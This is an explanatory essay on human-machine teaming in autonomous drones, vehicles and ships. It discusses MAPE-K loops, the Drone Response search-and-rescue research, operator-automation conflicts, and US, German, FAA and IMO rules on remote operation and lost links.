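MAPE-K is a common design for software that adjusts itself while running. The letters stand for monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, which are the four steps of a loop, and for the knowledge those steps share. For example, a drone might detect that its battery is low, work out that it cannot finish its search, plan a shorter route and fly it. The standard loop does not explicitly include a person who may be making plans at the same time.

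Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, add the person to each stage. They use examples from Drone Response, their system for search and rescue with several drones:

- In monitoring, the software also records the operator's instructions, workload and response times, and possibly gaze.
- In analysis, it shows the operator what each drone is doing and explains changes, such as a descent because of mist.
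- In planning, the operator can change the drones' goals, and the software can adjust its alerts if the operator starts to respond more slowly.
- In execution, people and drones carry out their parts of the plan.

This covers much of the chain that Tessier and Dehais described in 2012, but with more attention to what the operator needs to see. For example, Drone Response always displays essential alerts and ranks the rest from 1 to 5, leaving out lower-priority ones when there are too many. At Nogales, such a ranking could have distinguished an engine failure from the loss of a satellite link.

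The system also specifies what happens when the operator does not answer. If a drone detects a possible person in the water but rates the detection as unreliable, it prompts the operator to confirm or reject it. If the operator does not reply within a set time, the decision returns to the drone and the software logs the missed response. This prevents an endless wait, but the drone must then act on the same unreliable detection that triggered the request.

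Cleland-Huang and colleagues call a conflict between competing plans a tug-of-war. In their example, a drone flies close to a river to photograph the bank. Sunlight reflected off the water disturbs its sensors, and a failsafe starts to land it. The operator orders the drone to climb, but once the automation resumes, the reflections trigger another landing. The researchers argue that the system must let people or machines detect such cycles. As a simple solution, they suggest restricting the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it.

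A repeated cycle is better evidence of conflict than a single override, which may be a brief correction. But the monitor has to wait for the repetition. If each descent and recovery takes 10 seconds, two cycles take 20, and the drone may not have enough height for the second. The remedy always favours the operator, who may be wrong, as in the ISAE robot experiment. While the drone's autonomy is restricted, a lost link could also leave it without the failsafe it needs. The river example illustrates the idea but does not test whether software can detect such cycles reliably.

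### What the rules require

No federal standards govern remote assistance for driverless cars in the United States, according to Markey's office, so each company decides what delay is acceptable and what qualifications its staff need. Several companies told Markey that a vehicle that cannot reach its remote staff in time will seek a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. Because a failed or slow link triggers this response, the vehicle would not pull over just because the person at the other end of a working link was confused.

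Germany's remote driving ordinance took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It allows a qualified person at a control station to drive a vehicle on public roads within an approved area. The vehicle must be able to reach a safe state if the connection fails, so the system has to monitor the link. The requirements for operators centre on their qualifications and fitness to drive. Because the operator drives, there is less automation to conflict with than in a robotaxi, at least until the link fails and the vehicle acts alone.

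Standard US rules require the pilot of a small drone to keep it in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. Under the proposal, highly automated drones would mostly fly themselves while staff supervised them through a simplified interface. Operators would also have to plan for a lost link. Supervisors would have little manual control, so there would be fewer opposing commands to measure, but they could still misunderstand what a drone was about to do, as the Ressac crew did.

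The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is introducing its code for autonomous ships in stages. It planned a voluntary version for 2026 and a mandatory one from January 2032. The code sets goals for areas such as remote control, connectivity and alerts, and leaves much of the technical solution to the designer. A human master remains responsible for the ship, even when working from shore, and must have the means to intervene. This gives the master authority over the automation, but it does not ensure that either will detect a conflict between them in time.

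All three sets of rules address loss of the link. They govern the operator mainly through qualifications, duties and procedures rather than continuous measurement of attention. None centers on comparing the operator's goals with those of the automation.

Technical standards and research show a similar imbalance. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 groups of sources, including NASA, the FAA and the international standards body ISO. It lists 35 requirements for showing the robot's status to people and 10 for announcing mode changes, but only 9 for monitoring human performance. Its example of a monitoring requirement, that an autonomous teammate should monitor the person's actions and performance, comes from a conference paper, not a binding standard. None of its 21 subcategories is devoted to disagreement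 between person and machine, although some cover related matters, such as who is responsible for a task and how to override the robot.

These counts depend on which documents the researchers chose, and one strict requirement can matter more than ten recommendations. One FAA guideline in the collection does depend on monitoring the operator, because it recommends that automation adapt when the user "ignores a critical amount of information". To apply it, a designer has to decide how much ignored information is critical and how the system will detect that the operator has ignored it. The five experts Mavridou and colleagues interviewed all considered human performance monitoring essential. They thought measuring physical performance was feasible, but assessing a person's intentions or understanding was much harder.
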